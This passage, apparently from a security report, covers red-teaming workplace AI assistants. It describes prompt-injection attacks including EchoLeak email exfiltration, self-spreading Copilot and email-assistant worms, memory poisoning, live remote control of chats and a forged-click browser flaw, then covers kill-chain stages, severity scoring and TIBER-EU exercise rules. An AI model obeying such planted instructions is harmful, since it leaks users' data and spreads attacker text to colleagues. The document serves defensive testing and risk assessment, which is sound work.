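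Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knew of no attacks on customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that verdict. Even so, planted email got past Microsoft's defences again more than a year after the first patch, and each attack used a different route to get data out.

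### How planted text reaches other people and programs

EchoLeak affected only the employee who received the email. In other attacks, the planted text spreads further, and Brodt and colleagues classify this movement by the boundary it crosses.

An injected instruction can pass between agents working on the same task when each reads what the last one wrote, as *Prompt Infection* demonstrated in October 2024. It can also cross between applications. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, from August 2025, instructions in the title of a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user. The Assistant already had permission to open other apps, so the sender of the invitation could use the camera through it.

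Movement between users looks most like the lateral movement of an ordinary intrusion. The Morris II worm, a demonstration from March 2024, planted instructions in an email that an AI email assistant later read while drafting new messages. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain on the policy site Lawfare that the assistant copied the instructions into its drafts along with private data. When the user sent those drafts, the recipients' assistants could repeat the process.

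En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3*, a July 2026 blog post by Håkon Måløy, describes a similar worm in Copilot for Word. In its example, an attacker compromises a trusted website and hides instructions in a market analysis. An employee, unaware of this, downloads the analysis and gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot changes figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source, the same thing happens to the colleague's document, even if the original analysis is no longer there.

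Each step relies on something office workers do every day. Employees may use a downloaded document as a source, let Copilot edit their own drafts and share the results. The attacker doesn't steal anyone's account. The second document is more dangerous than the first because it comes from a colleague and contains genuine work.

The defences that matter for EchoLeak do little against the Word worm. The worm never has to send data out, so blocking every outside address would not stop it from corrupting a company's figures. However, it spreads only as fast as people reuse documents with Copilot, and someone who checks a report against its sources could notice a changed number. Måløy does not report how often the attack worked or how many documents it passed through in testing.

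Måløy's tests also show that blocking one attack text may do little to help. Microsoft's first fix stopped the original wording, but a new instruction worked on the same day Måløy confirmed this. As a second measure, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the worm on the newer GPT-5.6. The worm still worked when the post appeared on 28 July, and Måløy withheld the text of the attack.

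### Live control, poisoned memory and a forged click

Among the later stages in the sample, only reconnaissance was rarer than remote control, but a stronger example of remote control followed in August 2026. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Rubrik that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send prompts into the user's conversation, read Copilot's answers and decide what to ask next, whereas an email like EchoLeak's has to carry all its instructions from the start. An outsider with this access can do much of what Barracuda's team did from a stolen account, at least while the conversation lasts.

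Lahav calls ChatMate the first publicly documented attack of its type. Brodt and colleagues had already listed Reprompt, an attack from January 2026 in which Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from an attacker's server. Whether ChatMate was first depends on how much weight one gives the live, two-way exchange.

CoSnitch, which Varonis disclosed the same month, combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. Memory persists between conversations, so closing the chat may not remove the attacker's instructions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched the flaw on its servers.

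Some attacks on assistants need no planted text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker needed the victim to install an extension but did not need to confuse the model. Claude for Chrome failed to check whether the click was real, which its developers can fix like any other software bug. A red team that tests only for prompt injection would miss this flaw.

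### Where the stages fit badly

*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the January version by the security company Kodem, welcomes the idea of a chain but disputes several of its stages. It mainly objects that the paper treats jailbreaking as privilege escalation. Kodem argues that, in practice, an attacker's power depends on which tools the assistant may use and which actions require approval, and that many serious failures involve no jailbreak.

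EchoLeak supports this objection. Brodt and colleagues classify Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved material as privilege escalation, but the product normally works this way. If that stage required an actual jailbreak, EchoLeak would have three stages instead of four. Kodem also doubts that two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way.

Persistence raises the same problem. Brodt and colleagues define it as a foothold that lasts across separate sessions, yet they credit Reprompt with persistence within one session. By the stricter definition, Reprompt achieved remote control without persistence, a stage that remote control is supposed to need. ChatMate would raise the same question because it also operated inside a single conversation.

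The February revision addresses only part of Kodem's criticism. Kodem wanted the chain to include how attackers choose a target and adapt their text so that the assistant retrieves it. The new reconnaissance stage comes after the planted text has reached the model, so the chain still omits this preparation, although EchoLeak depended on it. Kodem also objected that some evidence came from news reports and blogs, and the revised list still includes both.

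Brodt and colleagues say that an attack need not include all seven stages. They say that reconnaissance and remote control are optional, and that text planted in a mailbox may never become active again. Neither of the two attacks that Schneier and colleagues work through in the Lawfare summary includes either of those optional stages. The stages are more useful as a checklist of what an attacker might try than as a score, because an attack with three stages can do more damage than one with five.

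*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), a study of an AI agent that acts on a user's own computer, uses a rival scheme that avoids the word "jailbreak". It takes five stages from MITRE's ATT&CK and adds one called context manipulation, in which the attacker corrupts the material the model works from so that the model produces what the attacker wants. This describes the central step of EchoLeak better, because the model neither broke its safety training nor ran the attacker's code.

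### Testing the stages separately

A red team that tests only complete attack chains learns little about the later steps if the first one fails. For example, if a filter catches the planted email, the team won't find out whether the assistant would have sent data to an outside server. The organisation can instead let the team start partway through the chain, just as an assumed-breach exercise can start with access to a mailbox, and test each control with harmless instructions and invented data.

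| Stage | Where the test starts | What the team checks | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A message or document from outside | Whether the assistant retrieves it and follows it | A filter, or a rule that keeps outside content out of sensitive tasks |
| Persistence | An assistant that has followed planted text once | Whether the text still acts in a new conversation | User approval before anything enters memory |
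| Command and control | A planted instruction already in memory | Whether the assistant fetches new instructions from outside | A block on unapproved addresses |
| Lateral movement | A document with a harmless planted instruction | Whether the instruction appears in a colleague's document | A check for instructions copied from input to output |
| Actions on objective | A planted instruction already in the context | Whether invented data leaves, or an action goes ahead without approval | Limits on outgoing traffic, and confirmation by the user |

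Such a test shows whether a control stops an attacker who has already reached it, but not how likely an attacker is to get that far. A report should therefore not present a weakness found in the last stage as a complete attack from outside.

Testing the later stages is worthwhile partly because researchers have paid them less attention. Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences and found much more work on initial access and jailbreaking than on what follows. They list three types of defence against lateral movement, three against remote control and none against reconnaissance. They also judge that every measure that can prevent a stage outright makes the assistant noticeably less useful. These ratings are their own and do not come from experiments.

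Controls outside the model also have a limitation. The OpenClaw study points out that software which checks an agent's actions cannot distinguish a tool request caused by an attacker from a legitimate one. Kodem still recommends such controls, and this is compatible with the study's point because a rule that forbids an assistant to contact unknown servers works regardless of who caused the request. EchoLeak got past a rule of this kind because the list of approved addresses included a service that would contact other servers on request.

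Detection is harder when each stage looks normal on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a defence against one type of attack does not observe a chain that combines several. In EchoLeak, the mail system would have recorded an incoming message, Copilot an ordinary question and the browser a request to a Microsoft address. A defender would have had to connect the three records to see a theft. A red team can test whether the organisation's security staff can do this.

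## Which starting conditions are realistic?

An exercise that begins partway through an attack assumes that the attacker's earlier steps succeeded. Most organisations would accept that a criminal could break into one employee's mailbox. They would learn much less from a red team that started with full administrator rights and ended up reading everyone's files, because an administrator with those rights can usually get access to the files anyway. The value of a result therefore depends on what access the organisation gave the red team at the start and whether a real attacker could have obtained it.

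### The airtight hatchway

Software vendors regularly receive reports of attacks that work only for someone who has already broken in. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, discusses such reports on a Microsoft blog under a name taken from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, "rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway".

Chen's *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side* discusses a vulnerability report about a program that would load a malicious file if someone had placed it in one of Windows's own system folders. Only an administrator can write to that folder, and an administrator can already do anything the file could do. Chen writes that using the program in the attack is "just adding style points". The finder argued that administrator rights are trivial to obtain because nearly all malware gains them early on. Chen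 answers that this makes no difference, because the program cannot defend itself against an administrator, who could switch off any defence it had.

*It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2026) applies the same argument to a report that an attacker could disable two security features by changing Windows settings. Only administrators can change those settings, which exist to let them turn the features off. Chen compares the report to a complaint that a door lock is insecure because it opens from the inside. Microsoft receives so many of these reports that Chen finished the post before realising it repeated an earlier post.

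By this reasoning, a report describes a vulnerability only if the attacker gains some power they did not have at the start. Many demonstrations with workplace assistants fail that test. An intruder who asks a stolen account's Copilot to summarise the owner's mail gets only information they could already read in the mailbox. A vendor can fairly reject that report, and bug bounties often exclude such findings.

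### What an assumed breach asks instead

Chen asks whether a product let someone cross a security boundary, a line that the system is supposed to stop attackers from crossing without new permission. An assumed-breach exercise tests an organisation by examining what someone who held this mailbox could reach, and whether anyone would stop them in time. The results can be alarming even when every product works as intended. Barracuda's red team got its payment because finance accepted new bank details by email, a weakness that no software vendor can patch.

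Even if administrator rights are trivial to obtain, as the finder claims, that does not justify the report to Microsoft, because the program gives an administrator nothing new. If true, the claim would matter a great deal to an organisation. An organisation whose intruders usually become administrators needs to know what they could do next and how quickly its staff would notice.

Chen makes a similar point with a film plot in which a hero sneaks behind enemy lines to turn off the shields. The flaw, Chen writes, is in "whatever was supposed to protect the switch", not in the shields. In a company, that protection consists of decisions about who becomes an administrator, how administrators sign in and who gets an alert when a security setting changes. A red team can reasonably test these, but the results belong in a report to the company, not a vulnerability report to Microsoft.

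Whether the assistant has a vulnerability and how exposed the customer is after a breach are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Chen's objection is fair when a red team assumes a breach and then publishes the result as a flaw in the assistant. A vendor may also be right that no vulnerability exists, but the customer remains as exposed as before.

### Four tests for a starting condition

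An organisation can use four tests to decide what access to grant, and readers can apply the same tests to a published exercise.

An exercise should start from access that real attackers obtain at a known rate. Showing that they could obtain it is not enough, because nearly any access is possible in principle, even to the chief executive's unlocked laptop. Without a rate, the exercise can still show what an attacker could do with the access, but not how worried the organisation should be.

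The chain should also end with the attacker able to do something that the starting access did not already allow. This test applies Chen's argument to exercises. Starting access here has to include every right the attacker held at the start, even those the red team did not use.

The report should declare every further condition the attack relied on. The victim may have needed a paid licence for the assistant or a setting that is off by default. Someone may have had to click a link, ask a particular question or approve a request. The organisation may also have told its security staff to ignore alerts during the exercise, or switched off a filter to save time.

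Finally, the attack should require the assistant, or the red team should measure how much the assistant contributed. Otherwise the exercise may be a sound test of the company's payment rules from which readers learn little about AI.

| Starting access | How a real attacker gets it | What it already grants | Further conditions to declare | Does the attack need the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
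| A stolen mailbox | Phishing, or a stolen password or session | Everything the owner can read, and the ability to write as the owner | Assistant licence, sign-in method, whether anyone watches sign-ins | Usually not, so the gain needs measuring |
| An email from a stranger | Anyone can send one | Nothing inside the organisation | Mail filter, the employee's question, any click | Yes, if the assistant takes the data |
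| A shared document | Through a compromised website, a supplier or a colleague's account | Control over that document's text | Who can edit it, who uses it, how the assistant comes to read it | Yes, unless the text would also mislead a person |
| An administrator account | Theft from one of a few people | Everything that administrator's role controls | The exact role, and which alerts its changes set off | Seldom |
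| A malicious plug-in | By persuading a user or administrator to install it | The permissions it received at installation | Who may install plug-ins, which warnings appeared | Only if it gains more through the assistant than it could take directly |

A stolen mailbox is a fair starting point, but the exercise shows further reach only if the intruder gains something new, such as a second person's account or a redirected payment, rather than a summary of mail they could already read. Barracuda's exercise meets that test but does less well at declaring its conditions and measuring what Copilot added.

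An email from a stranger is the most convincing of the five starting conditions because the sender has no access inside the organisation. Any internal data that reaches the sender is new access, so Chen's argument does not apply to EchoLeak. Sending the email takes almost no effort, so the useful rate is how often such a message gets past the filter and into the assistant's context. A red team that places its message directly in the mailbox has assumed that the filter fails, and it has to state that assumption in its report.

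Whether a shared document is a realistic starting point depends on who controls its text. In Måløy's demonstration of a worm in Copilot for Word, an employee downloaded a hostile document from a website, so the attacker needed no rights in the company. A red team that edits a file in a company folder starts with an insider's permission. Its attack can still count as reaching further into the organisation, provided that a colleague's assistant reveals something the person editing the file could not open. The red team should also check whether the assistant was necessary, because a false figure in a market analysis can mislead a human reader with no AI involved.

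Full administrator rights are usually unsuitable as a starting condition, for the reason Chen gives. But "administrator" covers many jobs, and someone who manages one document site may have no right to read another. If an assistant gave that person the second site's files, the attack would have crossed a boundary. If a report lists only "administrator access", readers cannot tell whether this happened, because they don't know what the account was already allowed to read. An exercise may also start from a full administrator account to test whether anyone notices a change in security settings, as long as nobody presents the change itself as a finding.

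A plug-in starts with whatever permissions someone gave it at installation. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome. This gives an attacker new access if the extension had no permission of its own to read the victim's Gmail. An extension that already had that permission could have read the mail without Claude. Getting someone to install the extension is a real obstacle, but people do install malicious software, as an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did in June 2026.

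### How Microsoft's severity ratings treat prerequisites

Vendors use severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, and those ratings depend partly on what an attacker needs. Microsoft's classification for AI systems covers prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user. It rates such a flaw Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click at least once. By that rule, the early versions of EchoLeak, which needed a click, would have been Important, and the route through Microsoft Teams that removed the click would have raised the flaw to Critical.

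Whether an attack fits the entry depends largely on the phrase "another user". An outsider whose email makes an employee's Copilot leak a contract has taken another user's data. An intruder who has signed in with the employee's credentials appears to Microsoft's systems as the employee, so asking that account's Copilot for the contract does not fit the entry.

Microsoft's classification for Windows treats clicks differently. It lowers some ratings when an attack needs "extensive" user interaction, such as typing in a web address or clicking through a warning. Clicking a link in an email does not count as extensive, so a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code on a victim's computer can stay Critical even if the victim has to click a link. By contrast, a single click lowers the rating for data theft by prompt injection to Important. Anyone who quotes a Microsoft severity rating for a chain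 should name the classification it came from.

Under the Windows classification, if an attacker can also combine a vulnerability with intended behaviour to produce a result in a more serious class, Microsoft rates the vulnerability at that class. This rule requires at least one vulnerability, and Barracuda's chain has none for Microsoft to raise, because Copilot, the mail system and the finance team all acted within their permissions. In the same classification, Microsoft sets aside administrator scenarios, which it says have no security concerns "by definition".

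For online services, including the mail and file systems behind Copilot, the starting account also matters. Microsoft's classification for those services relies partly on examples. In its example of a Critical authentication flaw, an attacker can sign in to another customer's systems, or as a highly privileged user, without the victim doing anything. In its example of an Important one, the attacker already has an account in the organisation and uses the flaw to gain more privilege there. An attack that requires a foothold in the same company therefore tends to get a lower rating, even if it would do that company as much damage.

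### What CVSS does with an account and a click

Many vendors also publish a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an open standard that rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit for security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit by multiplying four weights, using a formula set out in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database:

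Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV stands for attack vector (how close the attacker has to be), AC for attack complexity, PR for privileges required and UI for user interaction. In the easiest case, the attacker works over the network, meets no special difficulty, and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. The weights are then 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives about 3.9. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the weight for privileges falls to 0.62 and the result to about 2.8, as the online *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* also shows.

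The table extends the calculation to other starting conditions. Its last column gives the overall base score for a flaw that fully exposes a system's confidential data but does not alter or disable anything. These figures apply only if the harm stays within the flawed component.

| What the attacker needs | PR × UI | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account and no user action | 0.85 × 0.85 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
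| A user action | 0.85 × 0.62 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| An ordinary account | 0.62 × 0.85 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| An ordinary account and a user action | 0.62 × 0.62 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| An administrator account | 0.27 × 0.85 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

In this calculation, needing a stolen account lowers the score by one point out of ten, the same as needing a click by the victim. That equal weighting may be far from accurate for a particular company. PR has only three levels, so the score is the same whether criminals steal such accounts every week or have never stolen one. The weights are also not probabilities, so a fall from 3.9 to 2.8 does not mean that attacks become 28% less likely.

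Version 4.0 of CVSS, which FIRST released on 1 November 2023 according to NVD, records prerequisites in more detail. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that version 3.1 put very different obstacles under "high" complexity. Version 4.0 keeps attack complexity for defences that the attacker has to get around and adds a separate measure, attack requirements, for conditions that must already hold in the target. For example, a filter that an injected email has to evade would fall under complexity, while a non-default setting that the attack relies on would be a requirement.

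Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into passive and active. Interaction is passive if the user does something limited and involuntary, and active if the attack needs a specific, conscious action or leads the user to defeat a protection. EchoLeak needed an employee to ask Copilot an ordinary question, which seems to fit the passive category. The flaw could therefore be "zero-click" in Microsoft's terms but still require user interaction under CVSS, so a report should describe what the victim did as well as give the label.

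FIRST replaced the multiplication too. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of ratings, which its designers sorted into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and the designers used those comparisons to rank and score them. An analyst can no longer change a single factor to calculate how much one prerequisite lowers the score, because the effect depends on the other ratings. The new version also drops a setting called scope and has the analyst rate harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. Separate ratings suit an assistant, because a flaw may expose the mail and files it can reach without damaging the assistant itself.

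CVSS mainly rates individual flaws, but FIRST's guides for both versions allow an analyst to score several flaws together when one attack uses them in sequence (vulnerability chaining). The analyst should list each flaw and its own score beside the combined one, so that readers can see what the higher score is based on. Every step scored must be a flaw, as in Microsoft's rule for Windows, so CVSS cannot score a step that relies on a finance team accepting bank details by email.

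FIRST also warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, because the score measures severity and leaves out the threat and where the software runs. Customers can add ratings for both, but vendors and public databases typically publish only the base score. If a customer adds no ratings, the calculation assumes the worst case.

### From a stolen mailbox to a yearly risk

To know its risk, an organisation needs to know how often attackers obtain the starting access. Figures on email fraud do not show this directly. IC3's totals measure money lost, including in frauds that need no stolen mailbox, and Barracuda's figure of one in seven covers only accounts that intruders have already taken over. Calculating a takeover rate would require the number of mailboxes stolen in a year and the number that were exposed, and neither source's figure includes these.

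A company can use past incidents to make its own estimate of how likely a mailbox theft is, although it will miss thefts that nobody noticed. It also has to specify whether the estimate is for one particular mailbox or for any mailbox in the company, because the two probabilities can be very different. If each of 1,000 mailboxes has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that attackers steal at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

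This example uses invented numbers to show what an exercise contributes. A company estimates a 5% chance each year that criminals will steal an employee's mailbox, and a 10% chance that criminals who steal one will then redirect a large payment.

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

An assumed-breach exercise starts from a mailbox the organisation supplied, so it can only improve the estimate of the 10% chance that an attacker who controls a mailbox gets further. If the exercise persuaded the company that the true figure was 40%, its estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 2%. If the 10% stayed the same but the takeover rate could be anything between 1% and 20%, the yearly risk would lie between 0.1% and 2%. More exercises from the same starting point would not narrow that range.

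The 10% figure is also specific to the mailbox the red team received. Criminals often get the account of whoever happened to click a phishing link, and that person may have nothing to do with payments. If the organisation gives the red team the mailbox of someone who writes to the chief executive every day, the chain will probably succeed more often than it would from an average stolen account. The organisation could choose an account at random, or grant the valuable one and estimate separately how often criminals would get it.

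One defence may lower both numbers. In a chain like Barracuda's, security keys could stop attackers from phishing both the first mailbox and the chief executive's session. If the keys cut the 5% to 1% and the 10% to 2% (again, invented figures), the yearly risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.02%, a 25-fold reduction. A test that starts from an assumed breach would measure only the fivefold improvement in the second number, so it would understate the keys' benefit.

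### The Binance theft as a check on realism

In October 2026, criminals stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its findings on 3 November. The order of events in *Binance* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, shows how much work attackers can have to do to reach a starting condition that an exercise grants at the outset.

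In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a copy of the development tool Homebrew that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool and had clicked a malicious advertisement. Engineers use Homebrew to install all sorts of programs, so the same advertisement could have led someone with no interest in AI to download the tampered copy, although the headline makes AI-assisted coding sound like the cause.

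In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as an employer, held interviews and set a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets. They moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first transfer.

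An exercise that began with the second engineer's computer would therefore have started from a realistic condition, at least for a company that attracts attackers this patient. It would also have ended with much more access than that computer gave, since only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but that count and this one theft are not enough to calculate how often such attacks succeed. A "threat" might be a single phishing message or a campaign lasting months, and the count leaves out anything Binance failed to notice.

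In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the one new element in the attack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps used a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal also calls this the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has some interest in how people understand the case, but Segal's main advice, to run unknown code on a disposable virtual machine, "costs nothing".

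The theft is good evidence that real attackers will use a company's AI tool after they get in, but weaker evidence that they needed it. Reuters and Constantin report that the attackers used the tool to reach the two developers' systems, but neither explains what the tool did or whose permissions it had. If it only did what the compromised engineer was allowed to ask of it, Chen would find no vulnerability in it, and Binance's problem would be how much that engineer could reach. If it gave the attackers access that the engineer did not have, the tool itself failed to enforce a boundary. Landymore's phrase "a hijacked AI tool" fits both possibilities.

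Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the file means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Exercises can easily miss this condition. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the first victim will report the problem within the hour. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports it.

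The June intrusion shows that starting access can include knowledge as well as accounts. Binance closed off the infected computer and the credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and colleagues, and they used this to choose their next target. A red team that starts with an engineer's laptop but doesn't know who controls the wallets may be weaker than the attackers Binance faced. The organisation could give the team a short list of names along with the laptop, or let the team ask the company's AI assistant and record how long it takes to get the answer.

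## How is a multi-stage exercise planned and kept within bounds?

After settling the starting access, an organisation still has to decide what the red team should try to reach, what happens if the team gets stuck and who can stop the exercise. Financial authorities in the EU have published a detailed procedure for these decisions, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), which the European Central Bank (ECB) introduced in 2018. The current version is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the most important financial institutions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the binding rules, which closely follow TIBER-EU.

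In the United States, NIST's Special Publication 800-115 (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) gives general guidance on many kinds of technical security tests. It therefore covers red-team exercises in less detail, but it suits organisations that could not afford the EU procedure.

### The loss and the adversary

Under the EU rules, an institution first lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. It then lists the systems that support each function and sets at least one flag (an objective for the red team) for each system. In a test of payment fraud, the function would be paying suppliers, and the flag could be changing a supplier's bank details.

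Starting from the loss also determines how much attention to give the AI assistant. If a company asks a red team to try to misdirect a payment, the team will use Copilot only where it helps. If the company just asks the team to attack Copilot, it may get a list of odd Copilot behaviours, with no indication of which would cost the company money. The ECB lets the red team use any of the institution's computer systems as a way in or as a pivot, so an assistant can be part of the attack even if nobody listed it as critical. Microsoft's AI red team similarly advises, in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), starting from the harm a system could cause rather than from a list of attack techniques.

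Reaching the flag should prove that the loss could happen, without causing it. NIST suggests that a test can stop when one more action would do damage. For payment fraud, the control team could set up a fake supplier and a bank account that the company owns. The red team would reach its flag when finance staff changed that supplier's details, before any money moved.

The institution then hires a threat intelligence provider, an outside firm that studies attackers. The firm investigates who is likely to target the institution and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords or employees' posts online. The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals. Together, the scenarios must threaten the confidentiality of information, the integrity of data and the availability of a service. At most one may depart from what known attackers do. The ECB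 calls this exception "scenario-X" and suggests it for attacks that experts expect but nobody has seen yet.

That limit affects which attacks on an AI assistant an institution can test. A provider could justify a scenario with a stolen mailbox and a false invoice, since criminals commit this fraud constantly. A zero-click attack like EchoLeak would be harder to justify, because Aim Security knew of no customers harmed by it, so the attack might have to be the test's single scenario-X. The limit keeps a test from filling up with spectacular attacks that no criminal uses, but it also means that a new kind of attack gets little testing until criminals have adopted it.

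### Starting access, fallbacks and granted steps

In the insider tests that NIST describes, the red team usually receives the same access and information as an ordinary employee. The ECB also lets the institution explain its internal systems to the team, as long as an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or ethical limits could have learned the same things.

The red team then plans the chain of steps, which is easiest to do backwards from the flag. If the flag is a change to bank details, for example, finance staff will make the change only if the request looks genuine. The team could therefore try to take over a manager's account, or try to get false details into an answer from a finance officer's assistant. If one route fails, the team can try the other. The ECB expects the team's plan to contain several options for each phase of the attack, and the European Commission requires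 the plan to state what each expected route depends on.

Fallbacks also affect how much of a long chain gets tested. Suppose a chain without any has four steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success (an invented figure). The team would complete it only one time in 16, and on average would attempt fewer than two of the four steps:

1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ = 1.875

A second, equally good route for every step would raise each step's chance of success to 75% and the average number of steps tested to about 2.7. If the control team grants the red team every step it fails to complete, the exercise tests all four.

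The EU rules call a granted step a leg-up, which can be access to a system, a device or a piece of information. The European Commission allows one only when the red team cannot advance on its own and has no reasonable alternative, for example because it has run out of time. The ECB rules out handing over the flag itself or switching off security controls. The control team and a test manager from the supervising authority must both approve each leg-up, and the red team must list it in its report.

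Deciding when to grant a leg-up is harder. The red team's plan has to include possible leg-ups with deadlines, so that the decision doesn't depend on how persuasive a tester is during the exercise. The security firm mnemonic complains in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that TIBER-EU and its national versions often do not explain when or how to use them. The complaint has some basis, since the ECB's framework refers readers to its guidance for control teams for more on leg-ups, but the *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) does not discuss them. The firm advises giving the smallest possible leg-up and documenting it carefully.

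When an exercise uses an AI assistant, the smallest leg-up depends on which control stopped the team. If a mail filter blocks an email with planted instructions, switching the filter off would break the ECB's rule and expose everyone else in the company. The control team could instead put that one email directly in the recipient's mailbox and record that the filter had blocked it.

### The control team and the rules of engagement

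The ECB wants the control team to be as small as possible. The team needs a lead with the authority to take full control of the test, specialists who know the systems, and a senior executive to make the decisions the lead cannot make alone. Suppliers' staff can join if their systems are part of the test. The ECB's weekly estimates add up to between 412 and 954 hours of work for the lead over 60 to 63 weeks. A medium-sized company would need a much shorter exercise.

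The rules of engagement authorise the red team to carry out the plan, including actions that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into its systems. NIST distinguishes them from an ordinary assessment plan on this basis. They have to name the systems the red team may test and the ones it may not. In NIST's example, a company considers its payroll database too important to risk, so it lists the database's name and network address as excluded.

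Prohibited actions need the same precision. A ban on creating or changing files outside one folder is clearer to a tester than an instruction to avoid disrupting the business. The EU rules forbid some actions in every test, including uncontrolled changes to data, deliberate disruption of critical functions and attacks on systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB's framework also forbids blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. The red team must state in its plan how far it may go in deceiving staff. NIST warns that such tests can embarrass the people they fool, and says organisations should use the results to improve security, not to single anyone out.

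Testers also need a document to show if an employee challenges them. NIST suggests a one- or two-page memo that lists the permitted and forbidden activities, the systems covered and a contact in the organisation's security group. In a secret exercise, that contact must be on the control team.

### Stopping and cleaning up

An exercise shouldn't end just because the defenders have noticed it, since their response is part of what the organisation wants to observe. The ECB tells the control team to intervene only if the response would harm the business or unnecessarily involve outsiders, for example if the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or report a crime to the police. In those cases, the lead pauses the test and reveals as little as possible. The control team can also halt the exercise at any time if it fears damage to a system.

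If testers find signs of a real intruder during the test, NIST recommends that they report them immediately and stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds. The rules of engagement should already state who can let them resume.

Stopping an exercise is more complicated when the attack uses planted text, because the text stays where the assistant can read it after the testers stop. An order to stop therefore has to include removing the text. Writing an expiry date into the planted instructions isn't enough, because a model may ignore it. The red team should keep a list of where it has put every planted item and be able to shut down any server that receives data from the test.

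The European Commission requires testers to remove malware and backdoors, securely delete stolen passwords, and plan for backups that might later restore their tools. The ECB prefers to leave this work until the red team and the defenders have replayed the attack together, which can be up to ten weeks after it ends. That is too long to leave planted text where an assistant might retrieve it. The red team can save a copy as evidence and remove the original on the last day of the attack.

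### How the EU rules differ from NIST's guide

| | TIBER-EU | Regulation under DORA | NIST SP 800-115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, unless an authority uses it for DORA tests | Binding on the institutions that authorities select | Guidance |
| Systems | Live systems behind critical functions | The same | Whatever the plan lists |
| Basis for the attack | Research on likely attackers, with one optional exception | The same | The likeliest and the most damaging attacks |
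| Length of the attack | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks | Set in the plan |
| If the red team gets stuck | A leg-up, approved by the control team and the authority | The same, if no reasonable alternative exists | Try another weakness |
| Do the defenders know? | No | No | They may, though some tests are unannounced |
| Usual frequency | Every three years | At least every three years | Once a year may be enough for penetration tests |

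The three-year figure for DORA comes from *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman of the rules for the most significant banks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) explains how those banks can use the framework to meet the legal requirement.

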